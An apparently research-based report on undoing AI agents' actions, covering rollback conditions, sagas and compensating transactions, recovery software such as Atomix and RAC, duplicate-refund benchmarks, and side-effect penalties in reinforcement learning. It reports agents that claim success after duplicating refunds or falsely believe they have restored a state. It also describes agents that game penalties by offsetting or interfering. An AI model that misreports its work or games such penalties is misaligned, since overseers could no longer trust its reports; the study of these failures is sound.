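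Closing a browser tab can be as destructive as deleting a file if the tab contains an unsaved draft. In tests by Waghmare and Sufi, reopening the tab restored text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Text in an editor with formatting was lost in all three browsers. Drafts that the page had been saving in the browser as the user typed came back in all three. Waghmare and Sufi ran Safari through its normal desktop interface and the other two through automation, so the differences may not come from the browsers alone.

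The researchers built these small tests to check particular claims about undo. Each test used two or four short pieces of text, and repeating them showed only that the results were stable. The tests prove that a standard undo command can fail or do damage, but they don't measure how often this happens in real work. The later edits were all made after the agent's edits and before the recovery, so the tests didn't cover problems that a colleague could cause by saving a file halfway through a rollback.

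### Conditions for an exact rollback

Rollback requires a full record of the prior state, either saved before the action or kept in a version history. The record must include less visible parts, such as Git's merge markers or a database server's configuration files. If a backup omits them, the restored system may look right but behave differently.

Whoever undoes an action must also have the authority to restore the old state. Waghmare and Sufi count an action as exactly restorable only if the agent, or the person it acts for, can do this without anyone else's help. An audit log may show which access rights an agent removed, but the agent may lack permission to grant them again. An administrator might still be able to restore them exactly, but the time to recover then includes the wait for the administrator.

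Rollback fully undoes a change only if no one outside the system has seen, received or acted on the changed state. Restoring an earlier version of a web page removes a confidential price list from the site but not from the computers of people who downloaded it. This condition can fail within seconds, even when the backup is perfect.

Finally, the rollback must protect work that other people have done since the agent acted. It can reverse only the agent's own changes, or stop if a later change conflicts with them. A team can also prevent others from editing until it has checked the agent's work, though everyone then has to wait.

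All four conditions become harder to meet as time passes, because backups expire, permissions change, and more people see the result or build on it. The £40 refund from the shop's agent fails the third condition once the money reaches the customer's account. The shop can restore its own records to the previous day, but the customer still has the £40, so getting it back requires a new payment.

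## Compensating actions and sagas

If the customer pays the £40 back, the shop's bank statement shows two payments that cancel out. The second payment is a compensating action, a new action that offsets one that has already taken effect. Unlike rollback, it leaves the original action on record. In 1987 the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem used this idea in a method for handling long tasks. They split a task into steps, paired the steps with compensating actions, and called the result a saga.

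### Why a long task can't stay one transaction

Locks that a database transaction holds until it commits do little harm if they last a fraction of a second. But an agent might spend 20 minutes arranging a trip, most of it waiting for the client to choose a hotel. If all the arrangements were one transaction, the airline might have to lock the flight's seat count for 20 minutes while other customers waited to book.

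The trip also involves databases that belong to different companies. The usual way to commit changes in several databases together is two-phase commit. A coordinating program asks every database to guarantee that it can commit, and gives the order to commit only once all of them have done so. Each database has to keep its locks while it waits for the order. Zhang, Nodine and Bhargava (2001) point out in *Global Scheduling for Flexible Transactions in Heterogeneous Distributed Database Systems* that some databases don't offer this waiting state to outside programs, and that where they do, it can cause long delays.

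Many long tasks also affect things outside any database's control. Colombo and Pace give the example of an online bookshop in *Recovery within Long Running Transactions*. While an order exists only in the shop's own computers, the shop can return to an earlier state. Once it has booked a courier, it can't, because it doesn't control the courier's records and the parcel may already be on its way.

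### Steps and their compensations

A saga consists of steps T1, T2, …, Tn. Each step is a transaction that commits on its own and releases its locks, so nobody has to wait for the whole task. Every step except the last has a compensation, from C1 to Cn-1. The last step needs none because the saga is complete once Tn commits. A saga may end in only two ways:

- T1, T2, …, Tn
- T1, …, Tj, Cj, …, C1, for some j from 0 to n−1

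Either every step succeeds, or step j+1 fails and the system compensates for the j completed steps in reverse order. The order matters because later steps often build on earlier ones. Colombo and Pace's bookshop takes the books out of its stock count, then packs them and charges the customer, then books a courier. If no courier is available, the shop has to unpack the books before it adds them back to the stock count, because otherwise the count would include books that are still in a parcel.

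The system stores a compensation only after the step has succeeded. A step that fails halfway must therefore undo its own changes, which databases do by rolling back. An agent's tool may not do this. If a hotel's booking system stops responding, the agent may not know whether it has a room, and if it wrongly assumes that it doesn't, nobody will cancel the booking.

Running the compensations is called backward recovery. Forward recovery keeps the completed steps and tries to finish the task, usually by repeating the step that failed. It needs a reliable record of the task's progress, or the agent might book the hotel twice. Zhang and colleagues also allow alternatives specified in advance. In their travel example, a customer who can't rent a car gets a seat in a limousine, and the rest of the trip goes ahead.

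### A trip that fails at each step

Suppose a travel company's agent arranges a trip in three steps:

- T1: It holds a seat on a flight for a £50 deposit. C1 releases the hold, and the airline returns the full £50 within three days.
- T2: It books a hotel for £300. C2 cancels the booking, and the hotel returns £260 within five days and keeps a £40 fee.
- T3: It emails a confirmation to the client.

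The table shows what backward recovery would require at each point. It also includes a trip where every step succeeds but the agent has booked the wrong dates, and the client notices a day later.

| What goes wrong | Compensations | Money lost | Time to recover | Residue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 fails because the flight is full | None | £0 | None | None |
| T2 fails because the hotel is full | C1 | £0 | 3 days | A cancelled hold in the airline's records |
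| T3 fails because the email service is down | C2, then C1 | £40 | 5 days | Cancelled bookings and extra entries on the card statement |
| Every step succeeds, but the dates are wrong | C2, then C1, and a correction by email | £40 and some staff time | 6 days | The same, and a client who may have acted on the wrong dates |

The compensating actions take minutes. Nearly all the time to recover is spent waiting for refunds, which arrive in parallel, so the slowest refund determines the total.

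When the email service is down, forward recovery is much better than backward recovery. The agent can wait ten minutes and send the email again, or a member of staff can phone the client, and the company keeps both bookings. Cancelling the trip over a missing email would waste £40. When the hotel is full, repeating the request probably won't help, but the agent can look for another hotel before it cancels the flight.

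A saga would not correct the wrong dates, because no step failed. The system may already have discarded the compensations, and there was never one for the email. Sagas were designed for failures detected while the task is running, but an agent's mistakes are often discovered afterwards. A company that relies on compensation to limit an agent's mistakes therefore needs to keep the compensations after the task is done and write one for the last step too.

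### When a compensation is sound

Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern*, a guide for software developers, says a compensation should take account of other people's work instead of simply restoring the old data. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) sets a stricter condition, that after the compensation everyone else's work should stand as if the original step had never run.

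To put this in symbols, let S be the state of the system before a step T, and let CT be the step's compensation. The dependent transactions, dep(T), are those that read something T had changed. X is what actually happened: T, dep(T) and CT. Y is a history in which only the dependent transactions ran. The compensation is sound if, for some possible Y,

X(S) = Y(S)

where X(S) is the state that X produces when it starts from S, and likewise for Y(S).

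CT only has to undo T if nobody has read T's changes. Otherwise, the condition still holds if CT commutes with the other transactions (the order makes no difference) and those transactions would have done the same thing without T. The shop that subtracted a false delivery of 50 coats from its stock count met both requirements, because it had 100 real coats and sold only 30.

With only 20 real coats, the same compensation would fail. The false delivery raises the count to 70, the shop accepts an order for 30, and the count falls to 40. Subtracting 50 then gives −10, because the shop has sold ten coats it doesn't have. Without the false delivery, it would have refused the order and still had 20 coats.

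The flight hold can break the condition too, even though releasing it costs nothing. Suppose 49 of a plane's 50 seats are taken and the agent holds the last one. Another traveller tries to book, finds the flight full and goes to a different airline. The agent then releases its hold. X(S) has 49 seats taken, but Y(S) has 50, because the traveller would have bought the last seat. The travel company gets its full deposit back, but the airline has lost a sale and the traveller has lost a flight. Neither loss appears in the travel company's accounts, so a recovery cost based only on those accounts would be too low.

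Korth and colleagues also define a weaker condition for cases in which the two end states can't be exactly equal. The states only have to stand in some chosen relation R, written Y(S) R X(S). For example, R might require that any basic rule satisfied in Y(S) is also satisfied in X(S). If the rule is that an airline must not sell more seats than it has, releasing the hold meets the weaker condition. The coat shop fails even the weaker condition if its rule is that stock can't fall below zero.

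A compensation can sometimes repair other people's work as well as undo its own step. An agent might add a false invoice for £600 to nine real ones that average £100. A reporting program then calculates an average of £150 over all ten. Deleting the invoice leaves the report wrong, but the compensation can correct it without going through all the invoices again:

(10 × £150 − £600) / 9 = £100

This works only if a log records that the reporting program read the false invoice and somebody wrote the compensation with that report in mind. It can't correct a decision a manager has already made based on the £150 figure.

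Sagas make such problems more likely because they release locks early, which exposes each intermediate state to other people and programs. The more of them that can see unfinished work, the more a compensation may have to repair. A company can limit the exposure by marking unfinished work as provisional or by showing it only to programs whose results it knows how to correct.

### Where to put the step that can't be undone

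The £50 hold only reserves a seat. To complete the trip, the agent also has to buy a non-refundable £400 ticket. No compensating action can recover that money, so the agent should buy the ticket as late as possible.

*A transaction model for multidatabase systems* (Mehrotra, Rastogi and colleagues, 1992) describes tasks that span several databases and whose steps may be compensatable or retriable. A compensatable step, like the hotel booking, is one that a later action can offset. A retriable step, like an email to a working address, is certain to succeed if the program repeats it often enough. Zhang and colleagues, who credit Mehrotra and colleagues with the full classification, call a step that is neither compensatable nor retriable a pivot. Their example is also a non-refundable plane ticket, which may no longer be available when the program tries again to buy it.

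To make sure that a task can always finish or back out, the system commits the compensatable steps first, then the pivot, then the retriable steps. For the trip, the order is:

1. Hold the seat and book the hotel.
2. Buy the ticket.
3. Send the confirmation email.

If the ticket has sold out, the company can cancel the hotel and release the hold for £40. If the agent had bought the ticket first and then found every hotel full, the company would have lost £400. The agent can't unsend the email either, but the email belongs after the ticket because the agent can keep trying to send it until it goes through. If the agent sent it earlier, the client might receive a confirmation for a trip that never happens.

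A task of this kind can have at most one pivot. A trip with non-refundable tickets from two airlines has two pivots. Whichever ticket the agent buys first, the other may then be unavailable, leaving the first useless. The company can pay more for a refundable ticket, which makes that step compensatable, or accept the possible loss.

The ordering rule also protects only against later steps that fail. If the agent buys a ticket to the wrong city, the company loses £400 even if every step succeeds. But the rule identifies the best place for an approval prompt. Just before the agent buys the ticket, a person can check the whole trip and reject it at a cost of £40, compared with £440 a minute later.

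### Compensations that fail

Zhang and colleagues describe a transfer of $100 between two bank accounts, neither of which may go below zero. The bank can compensate for the withdrawal by paying the $100 back in, because accounts usually have no upper limit. It may be unable to compensate for the deposit, because the recipient may already have spent the money. The bank should therefore make the withdrawal first. If the account is short of money, the withdrawal fails and there is no deposit to reverse. If the withdrawal succeeds, the bank can repeat the deposit until it goes through. This order doesn't help if the agent has chosen the wrong recipient, and some kinds of payment can't be recalled at all.

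A saga that stops halfway through its compensations has reached neither of its two permitted endings. Designers therefore require that a compensation, once started, eventually finishes, even if the system crashes partway through. Zhang and colleagues assume that a compensation will succeed if the system keeps retrying it. This assumption is reasonable when a server is down for an hour, but not when a hotel refuses to cancel a booking.

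At that point a person usually has to take over. In the bookshop example, the system notifies a human operator, and the system in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports failed compensations to the agent's user. The time to recover then depends on when that person is available and what they can negotiate. In NIST's 2012 categories, the incident may go from "regular", with a predictable recovery time, to "extended", with an unpredictable one.

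Some steps can be only partly compensated for. Enterprise Integration Patterns, a website on designs for connecting business software, gives the example of a letter in a mailbox, which will be delivered whatever the sender does next. The sender can mail a correction, but the recipient may act on the first letter days before the correction arrives.

### Who decides what is equivalent

When a customer returns a coat, the shop can give a full refund or store credit. If it has also ordered a replacement from its supplier and added the customer to a mailing list, it has to decide whether to reverse those actions too. The database can't determine which of these choices is right. In an example from *Separating compensation concerns and programming them with compensating automata* (2012), the compensation for the same payment depends on the customer's history. Customers who have bought something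 before get a free refund, while first-time customers pay a charge.

The other party may reject compensation that the company considers fair. *Compensating Transactions*, a set of University of Washington course notes, points out that contract law deals extensively with which compensations are appropriate. Gray also listed legal redress as one way to correct a bad transaction. If a client whose trip was booked for the wrong week rejects the refund and sues, the time to recover can grow from six days to a year or more.

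In Colombo and Pace's bookshop example, the shop sends an apology if a customer cancels too late to stop the parcel. The program can record that compensation as successful, although the customer still has unwanted books and has paid for them. Whoever writes the compensations for an agent therefore helps decide what counts as recovery. If they decide without asking the people affected, the recovery cost may look lower than it is.

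### The price of a compensable action

The cancellation fee is in the hotel's terms, so the company can look it up before the agent books a room. It doesn't have to know why or how often the agent might book the wrong hotel. The recovery rule therefore suits compensable actions well, as long as the compensation works and the company has counted the residue. After j completed steps, the money lost is the sum of the j fees. The recovery time is the longest of the waits if the compensations can run in parallel, and the sum of the waits if each has to finish before the next begins.

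For the trip without the ticket, the fees come to £40 and the refunds take five days. A company that allows a loss of £50 and a week's delay could let the agent book such trips unsupervised, if it also accepts the residue. If it allowed only three days, it could not, even though the loss would be the same. Adding the non-refundable ticket raises the possible loss to £440, which is above the £50 limit.

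Limiting the damage from each mistake doesn't limit the total, as with the misfiled invoices. Enterprise Integration Patterns recommends compensation when errors are rare or easy to undo. A £40 hotel cancellation fee averages 4p per trip if one trip in 1,000 is cancelled, but £8 if one in five is.

Colombo and Pace describe a program that makes provisional bookings with several businesses and stores one action to confirm each booking and another to cancel it. The program runs all the confirmations if every booking succeeds, and all the cancellations if any fails. If the hotel offered free holds, the agent could arrange the trip this way and cancel at no charge, though other travellers might find the hotel full in the meantime.

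Many cancellation fees rise with time. The hotel might charge £40 until two days before arrival and the full £300 after that, so the cost of cancelling a booking with the wrong dates depends on when someone notices the mistake. Unless the company has a check that reliably catches such mistakes before the deadline, it should use £300 as the price of cancelling.

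## Agents that hold back or undo their own actions

A developer has to list a saga's steps in advance and pair them with compensations. An agent chooses each tool call after reading the result of the last one, so no such list exists. If the hotel is full, the travel company's agent might try another city and then change the flight. Some researchers have built software that holds back an agent's actions until the task is settled. Others log the agent's actions and, after a failure, work backwards through the log to undo them.

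### Holding actions back until the task is settled

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, describe a layer of software between an agent and its tools. Atomix doesn't need to know the steps in advance, but it does need a description of each tool, which takes about 17 lines of code. The description identifies the data or account the tool touches, says how to undo its effect if that is possible, and assigns the effect to a class:

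- Bufferable effects, such as writing a local file, wait until the end of the task. Atomix then applies or discards them.
- Reversible effects, such as booking a hotel, happen at once. If the task fails, Atomix runs their compensations in reverse order.
- Irreversible effects, such as sending an email or transferring money, also wait. The agent receives a message that the email is in a queue, and carries on.

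Atomix groups these effects into a transaction and records them as they arise. Once all tool calls have finished, the program that manages the agent closes the transaction to new effects. Atomix then waits for any earlier work on the same bookings or accounts to finish, and commits. It releases irreversible effects only at that point. Older systems handle the output commit problem the same way.

Waiting for earlier work matters when several agents share data, for example when one cancels an order while another changes its delivery address. In 100 runs with four agents competing in this way, Atomix allowed no conflicting changes, while agents without coordination made about five per run.

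Mohammadi and colleagues tested recovery by giving 30 customer-service tasks from a simulated shop to GPT-4.1 and making each tool call fail with a set probability. A task counted as a clean success only if it left no duplicates or half-finished changes. At a 30% fault rate, Atomix succeeded cleanly in 57% of tasks, while six of the seven alternatives each did so in 0 to 7%. The seventh, checkpoint replay, which restores the agent's saved progress and continues from there, reached 53%, one task fewer than Atomix. The two remained statistically tied on a larger set of 114 tasks.

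The two methods differed much more in a test with emails. The researchers set up 500 tasks that had to be abandoned for reasons such as a failed tool or a timeout, and counted how often the confirmation email went out anyway:

| Method | Invalid emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensation after the fact, as in a saga | 400 |
| Atomix, with the email tool in the wrong class | 300 |
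| Checkpoint replay | 200 |
| Atomix, with the email tool in the right class | 0 |

Atomix sent no invalid emails and, like every other method, still delivered all 500 emails from tasks that succeeded. Two older methods also sent no invalid emails, but they needed more code for each tool. Even 500 clean trials are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 0.7%. The result also depends on somebody having classified the tool correctly, because with the wrong class the email is sent without being held.

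Atomix can't guarantee that two irreversible effects happen together. It releases them one after the other, so if the second keeps failing, the first can't be undone. Sagas have the same problem when a task involves two non-refundable tickets. In both methods, outsiders can also see reversible effects before the task is settled.

A more serious limit is that Atomix, like sagas, doesn't catch mistakes in tasks that finish normally. If the office agent attaches the payroll file to a routine email and every tool call succeeds, Atomix sends it. The software allows a further check just before the commit, but Mohammadi and colleagues leave its content to others. A company could put an approval prompt there.

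### Working backwards through a log

RAC, the system by Perera and colleagues, lets tool calls take effect immediately and prepares to reverse them. It records each call in a permanent log, with its inputs, its result and whether it succeeded. When a call fails, RAC goes through three stages:

1. It repeats the call if the fault looks temporary.
2. It asks a language model for an alternative tool and tries that.
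3. If both fail, it reads the log backwards and runs a compensation for each completed call.

RAC undoes the actions the agent actually took, starting with the last, so it needs no plan. It does need each action paired with one that compensates for it, such as "book flight" with "cancel flight", along with any details the compensating action requires, such as the booking reference. Developers can supply these pairs in the agent's settings or in a tool's MCP description. Otherwise, RAC uses a language model to work them out. After undoing the actions, RAC reports to the agent what it has undone. For example, if an agent has changed a customer's flight but can't change the hotel, RAC would report that the flight is back to the original and that the agent should not charge a change fee.

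SagaLLM, which Chang and Geng published in 2025, stays closer to the original sagas. A language model plans the whole task with its compensations, a person checks the plan, and a model turns it into a program. If something unexpected happens, the system plans again.

Perera and colleagues compared RAC with SagaLLM on five planning tasks, with three runs each. RAC averaged between 14 and 32 seconds per task and used 9,000 to 33,000 tokens, the units of text that determine what a model costs to run. SagaLLM took 106 to 646 seconds and used 52,000 to 250,000 tokens. RAC was also faster on customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop, and used slightly fewer tokens. On telecom tasks it was slower, taking 58 seconds compared with SagaLLM's 32, and used 76% more tokens. But it completed 99% of those tasks, while SagaLLM completed 2% and mostly handed the rest to a human.

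The comparison may be unfair to SagaLLM. Perera and colleagues could not get its published code to run and rebuilt parts of it themselves, and they were testing their own system against it. Three runs per task are also too few to establish a success rate.

One of their harder tasks resembles the travel company's problem. The agent books flights for three people, the third booking always fails, and the agent must cancel the first two. RAC did this in two of three runs and SagaLLM in one, while an ordinary agent failed every time, even with instructions to undo its work. When the researchers switched to GPT-5.4, a model with stronger reasoning, RAC and the other systems failed in all three runs.

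Agents can also undo too much. On another task, which could not be completed, SagaLLM ran without its usual limits and made about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it stopped. The tools were simulated, but a real hotel or bank might charge for each call.

RAC treats a tool as having no side effects if it can't find a compensation for it. Perera and colleagues chose this default because many harmless tools, such as one that prints text on a screen, have no opposite, and stopping at each of them would make the agent useless. But an email tool has no opposite either, so RAC would skip the email during a rollback and could report that it had undone everything. MCP's cautious treatment of unlabelled tools is the safer default for deciding what an agent may do unsupervised.

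Undo is better suited to repair work in data centres, because the operator controls most of the systems involved. Chen and colleagues built STRATUS (2025), a group of agents that diagnose and repair faults in cloud services. If an attempted repair makes the service worse, STRATUS undoes it before trying another. On two sets of test problems, it fixed at least 1.5 times as many faults as earlier agents.

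### Whether models recover without special software

In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) tested agents that operate a computer with mouse and keyboard. They collected successful runs and kept only those that succeeded every time the same actions were replayed. They then returned to a point in the middle of a run, had a model take actions that disrupted the task, and let the agent try to get back. Finally, they replayed the rest of the original actions and counted the recovery only if the task still succeeded and the screen matched the earlier one. Replaying the actions catches hidden damage, such as an altered settings file, that a screenshot would miss.

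Without being asked, the agents rarely tried to return to an earlier state. EvoCUA-32B, the strongest openly available model in the test, recovered in fewer than 1% of cases. When the researchers asked the agents to return to the earlier state and showed them what it looked like, the success rate rose by an average of 17.86 percentage points, but even the best models often failed.

Adding such recovery attempts to whole tasks made little difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6's task completion rate rose from 70.3% to 71.8% and Qwen3.5-9B's from 38.8% to 41.6%, but with only two runs each, these gains could easily be chance. Two models that were poor at recovery did slightly worse with it. Some agents failed because they continued as if they had restored a state when they had not. One kept looking for a font in a menu that was no longer on the screen. An agent's report that it has undone an action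 is therefore weak evidence, and something outside the agent should check it.

Choosing which earlier version to restore is a separate problem. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) gives the example of a document with an approved version and a later one that has failed a check. Software that always restores the newest version will restore the faulty one. The agent may then happen to repair it, and a test that covers only the finished document would count this as a good recovery.

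In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what people want from an agent that has already caused harm. They collected 1,130 comparisons between recovery plans and trained a small model to predict which plan people would prefer. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote ten plans for each problem and carried out the one the small model scored highest.

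In one of the 50 test problems, the agent has posted employees' private data in a company's public chat channel. In the example, it deletes the message, checks who still has access to the file, shares the file in the right channel and tells the people concerned. Across all the problems, human judges preferred the agent with the trained model to the plain one by 120 rating points, which corresponds to winning 67% of comparisons.

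That figure measures which of two attempts people preferred, and both attempts may have left damage behind. The judges of the written plans tended to favour quick, narrow repairs over thorough ones, but agreement between two people who judged the same pair was only slightly better than chance, at 0.15 on a scale where 1 is perfect. An organisation therefore can't leave the agent to work out what counts as an acceptable state.

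### When an agent can't tell whether it has acted

Logs and compensations are useful only if the agent knows what it has done. Suppose the shop's agent requests a £40 refund and the payment company doesn't answer in time. The request may never have arrived, the reply may have been lost after the company paid, or the request may still be in a queue. The agent sees the same timeout in all three cases. If it tries again, the customer may receive £80, and if it gives up, the customer may receive nothing.

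*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the same business tasks with and without a lost reply. Agents completed 83.5% of the tasks normally, but only 46.7% when a reply was lost. Agents that just repeated the call duplicated an action in 53.3% of trials. These agents ran on two small Llama models, so the results are weak evidence of how the strongest models would perform.

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine more recent models on six simulated services. The better models checked whether an action had gone through before repeating it. When the service had acted and only the reply was missing, they duplicated the action in 0.5% of cases. But when the request was still on its way, they duplicated it in 56% of cases, because they checked, found nothing and sent the request again before the first one arrived.

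Li proves that no amount of checking can guarantee exactly one refund without a limit on how long a request may remain in transit. An agent that always completes the refund within a time T of a timeout when the first request was lost must send a second request by T. Suppose the first request was only slow and takes effect after a delay δ, and new payments take a time λ to appear in the records. If δ > T + λ, the agent sees exactly what it would have seen before T if the request had been lost, so it sends the second request and the customer receives two refunds.

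If the payment company guarantees that every request takes effect within a time Δ or not at all, the agent can wait for Δ + λ and then check. The alternative is an idempotency key, a unique label that the agent attaches to a request. The service acts on each key only once and answers any repeat with the original result, much like the numbered instructions that stop a cash machine from paying twice. Li compared the two remedies for slow requests:

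| Method | Correct with a fixed 90-second delay | Correct with delays from 40 seconds to 2 hours | Average time per task with the longer delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent left to itself | 39% | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 99% | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait an hour, then check | Not tested | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Keys on every request, attached by software | 93% | 94% | 1.5 minutes |

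Waiting works well if the delay is short and known. Keys work in both cases, but only if the service supports them. In the simulation's standard version, only two of the eleven kinds of request that needed a key supported one. The remaining duplicates occurred because some agents sent the first request without a key or changed the key when they repeated it.

An unreliable way of checking can be worse than none. When a service offered no way to look up past actions, the better models usually asked a human and duplicated 13% of actions, but when they could look, they trusted what they saw and duplicated about 30%. Software that was supposed to check for the agent had a similar effect on one model, GPT-6 Sol, which asked for help less often and duplicated more of the slow requests.

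In 90% of the cases with a duplicate, the agent reported completing the task. A shop that relies on such reports would learn of a double refund only from its accounts or from a customer who pointed it out, which could take weeks.

In *Permission to Retry*, Marla and Bhatnagar (2026) studied what an agent should do when the confirmation of a refund is lost and it doesn't know whether the payment went through. In some cases, the confirmation is lost just before the agent's permission to pay expires. They argue that permission to look up the old payment should be separate from permission to make a new one. They tested four fixed recovery policies, without a language model, in 42 scenarios on each of two systems. Only the policy that looked up the earlier payment and never sent another passed every scenario. It completed 21 refunds, correctly refused 15, and left six unresolved with the money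 set aside. The policy that resent the payment with the old permission and a new key passed 30.

*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that lists every situation that fits the evidence so far. It blocks an action that would add to the harm in even one of those situations, however unlikely, and uses probability only to choose among the remaining actions. It applies the same rule to compensations, which are actions meant to undo earlier ones, because a cancellation can time out too. It declares a task complete only if the task is complete in every listed situation.

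With this protection in place, two small models safely completed 30 of 58 tasks when a planning program advised them on the next step, and nine without the advice. In a separate test without language models, the planner completed 28 of 37 cases, as many as some simple fixed rules did. All of these methods received a full list of the ways each simulated service could behave, which real services don't supply.

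### From benchmark seconds to days

Most of these tests begin when a tool fails or after somebody has identified the harm. They leave out the time spent noticing a mistake, which was 25 of the 31 hours in the case of the merged J. Smith records. They also replace slow outside parties with simulations. In Li's tests, a human operator answers within 15 minutes and knows exactly what happened, except in one variant where nobody answers.

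Fixing the trip with the wrong dates took six days, nearly all of it spent waiting. If software like RAC cancelled both bookings in 15 seconds, making it ten times faster would save less than 14 seconds. The six refunds that Marla and Bhatnagar's policy left unresolved have no recovery time until the payment company answers.

The tests are more useful for finding out whether recovery is possible. A company can ask its suppliers which requests accept idempotency keys and how long a request may stay in transit. It can cut the connection just after a test payment and see what its agent does. It can also make a task fail halfway and compare the agent's account of the rollback with the records.

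An agent may not have an undo function. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works related to agents that keep information from one task to the next, including records of their permissions and commitments. These works focus more on storing and retrieving that information than on correcting or recovering it, and the survey describes rollback as the rarest capability.

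## Measures of reversibility from research on side effects

Rollback, compensation and sagas repair damage after an agent has acted. Researchers who study side effects have tried to score an action before the agent takes it, by how much harder it would be to get back to other states of the world afterward. Most of their agents learned through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually shifts toward the actions that earn more.

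An agent's reward usually covers only its goal. A robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room earns the same number of points whether or not it knocks over a vase, and slightly more for knocking it over if the vase is on the shortest path. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, defines a side effect as a disruption of the agent's environment that is unnecessary for achieving its objective. Designers can add a penalty for breaking vases, but they can't list everything else in the room. They also can't forbid all irreversible actions, because some goals require them, as making an omelette requires breaking eggs.

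The usual answer is a general penalty that the agent pays for changing its surroundings. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the total reward at each step as

r(s, a) − β · d(s₁; s₁′)

The reward for taking action a in state s is r, the state that follows is s₁, and the baseline state is s₁′. The function d measures how far s₁ is from s₁′, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalized. With a suitable β, the agent won't break a vase to save two steps but will still break eggs to make an omelette. A large enough reward can outweigh any such penalty, whereas the limit K in the recovery rule stays fixed however useful the action is.

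### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues, who worked at the AI company DeepMind, built their measure from the number of steps an agent needs to get from one state to another. The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ]

where N is the number of steps the journey takes, γ is a discount factor of at most 1, E is the average over chance events, and the maximum is over all the ways the agent could behave. With γ = 0.99, the scores for a return journey are:

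| Steps needed to return | Reachability R | Penalty 1 − R |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99¹⁰ = 0.904 | 0.096 |
| 100 | 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.366 | 0.634 |
| No return possible | 0 | 1 |

If chance plays no part, the score R can be converted into a time to recover of N = ln R / ln γ steps. With γ = 0.99, the score halves every 69 steps, and a return that takes 1,000 steps scores 0.00004, which in practice counts as never returning. Whoever chooses γ therefore decides how long a recovery can take and still count. With γ = 1, R is the probability of ever returning, however long it takes.

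The score is harder to interpret when recovery is uncertain. An action with a 50% chance of return in 10 steps and a 50% chance of no return scores 0.452, about the same as one with a guaranteed return in 79 steps. An organisation that sets limits by the slowest recoveries would treat these two actions very differently.

The penalty 1 − R, which Krakovna and colleagues call unreachability, has another weakness. It reaches its maximum as soon as the agent can't restore the baseline state exactly, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Relative reachability instead averages the loss over all possible states:

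d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

The sum runs over every state y in the set S, and |S| is the number of states. Each term is how much harder y is to reach than it would have been from the baseline, or zero if y is easier to reach.

A three-by-three room with a crate in the middle shows the difference. The agent can push the crate but not pull it. For simplicity, suppose that only the crate's position matters and that γ = 1. From the middle, the agent can get the crate to all nine squares. If it pushes the crate against the top wall, it can still push the crate sideways into either top corner, so the crate can reach only three squares and the penalty is 6/9, or 0.67. If it then pushes the crate into a corner, the crate is stuck and the penalty is 8/9, or 0.89. Unreachability gives 1 in both cases because the crate can't get back to the middle, so the agent has no reason to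 avoid the corner.

Krakovna and colleagues found the same pattern in a gridworld, a small simulated world of squares. A box blocked the way to the goal, and the shortest path pushed the box into a corner. Agents with the unreachability penalty took that path, while agents with the relative reachability penalty took a slightly longer one that left the box movable.

### What to compare with

The choice of baseline state s′ matters as much as the formula. If s′ is the agent's starting state, which is the obvious choice, the agent is also penalized for irreversible changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the agent receives a penalty unless it stops the customer from eating it. Agents that compared reachability with the starting state took the sushi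 off the belt, a behavior the researchers call interference.

A recovery check can reward an undo that also erases other people's changes. When Waghmare and Sufi undid an agent's change to an SQLite database, the procedure also deleted a row that somebody else had added, and the result matched the original state perfectly.

A second baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing from the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent no longer has a reason to interfere. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz similarly judged a compensation against a history in which the original step never ran.

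This inaction baseline creates a different problem. In another test, a vase travels along a belt and will break at the end, and the agent earns 50 points for lifting it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent is penalised for it at every step. Agents with a discounted reachability penalty rescued the vase, collected the points and then put it back on the belt to break, which is called offsetting. The equivalent for the shop's agent would be to issue a £40 refund, record the task as complete, and then charge the customer £40 again.

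The third option, stepwise inaction, compares the current state with the state that would have followed if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is then penalized once for rescuing the vase and gains nothing by breaking it. With this baseline, agents using either relative reachability or the attainable-utility measure described below avoided interference, offsetting and pushing the box into the corner.

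An action's effects can come later. An agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt breaks nothing at that step, and by the time the vase breaks, it would break even if the agent did nothing. Krakovna and colleagues therefore take the state after the action and the state after doing nothing, simulate what would follow from each if the agent stopped acting, and compare the results. Even then, an agent that has already been penalized for putting the vase on the belt has no further reason to take it off before it breaks.

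Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline. If an agent driving on a winding road stops steering, the car crashes, so compared with that baseline the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee over the seats. *Avoiding side effects by considering future tasks* instead uses a reward for staying able to do later tasks, which also needs a baseline. Without one, the agent interfered with changes in its environment that it had not caused.

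### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a set of extra goals and penalises it for changing how well it could pursue them. Economists put a similar value on keeping options open. The penalty for action a in state s is

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

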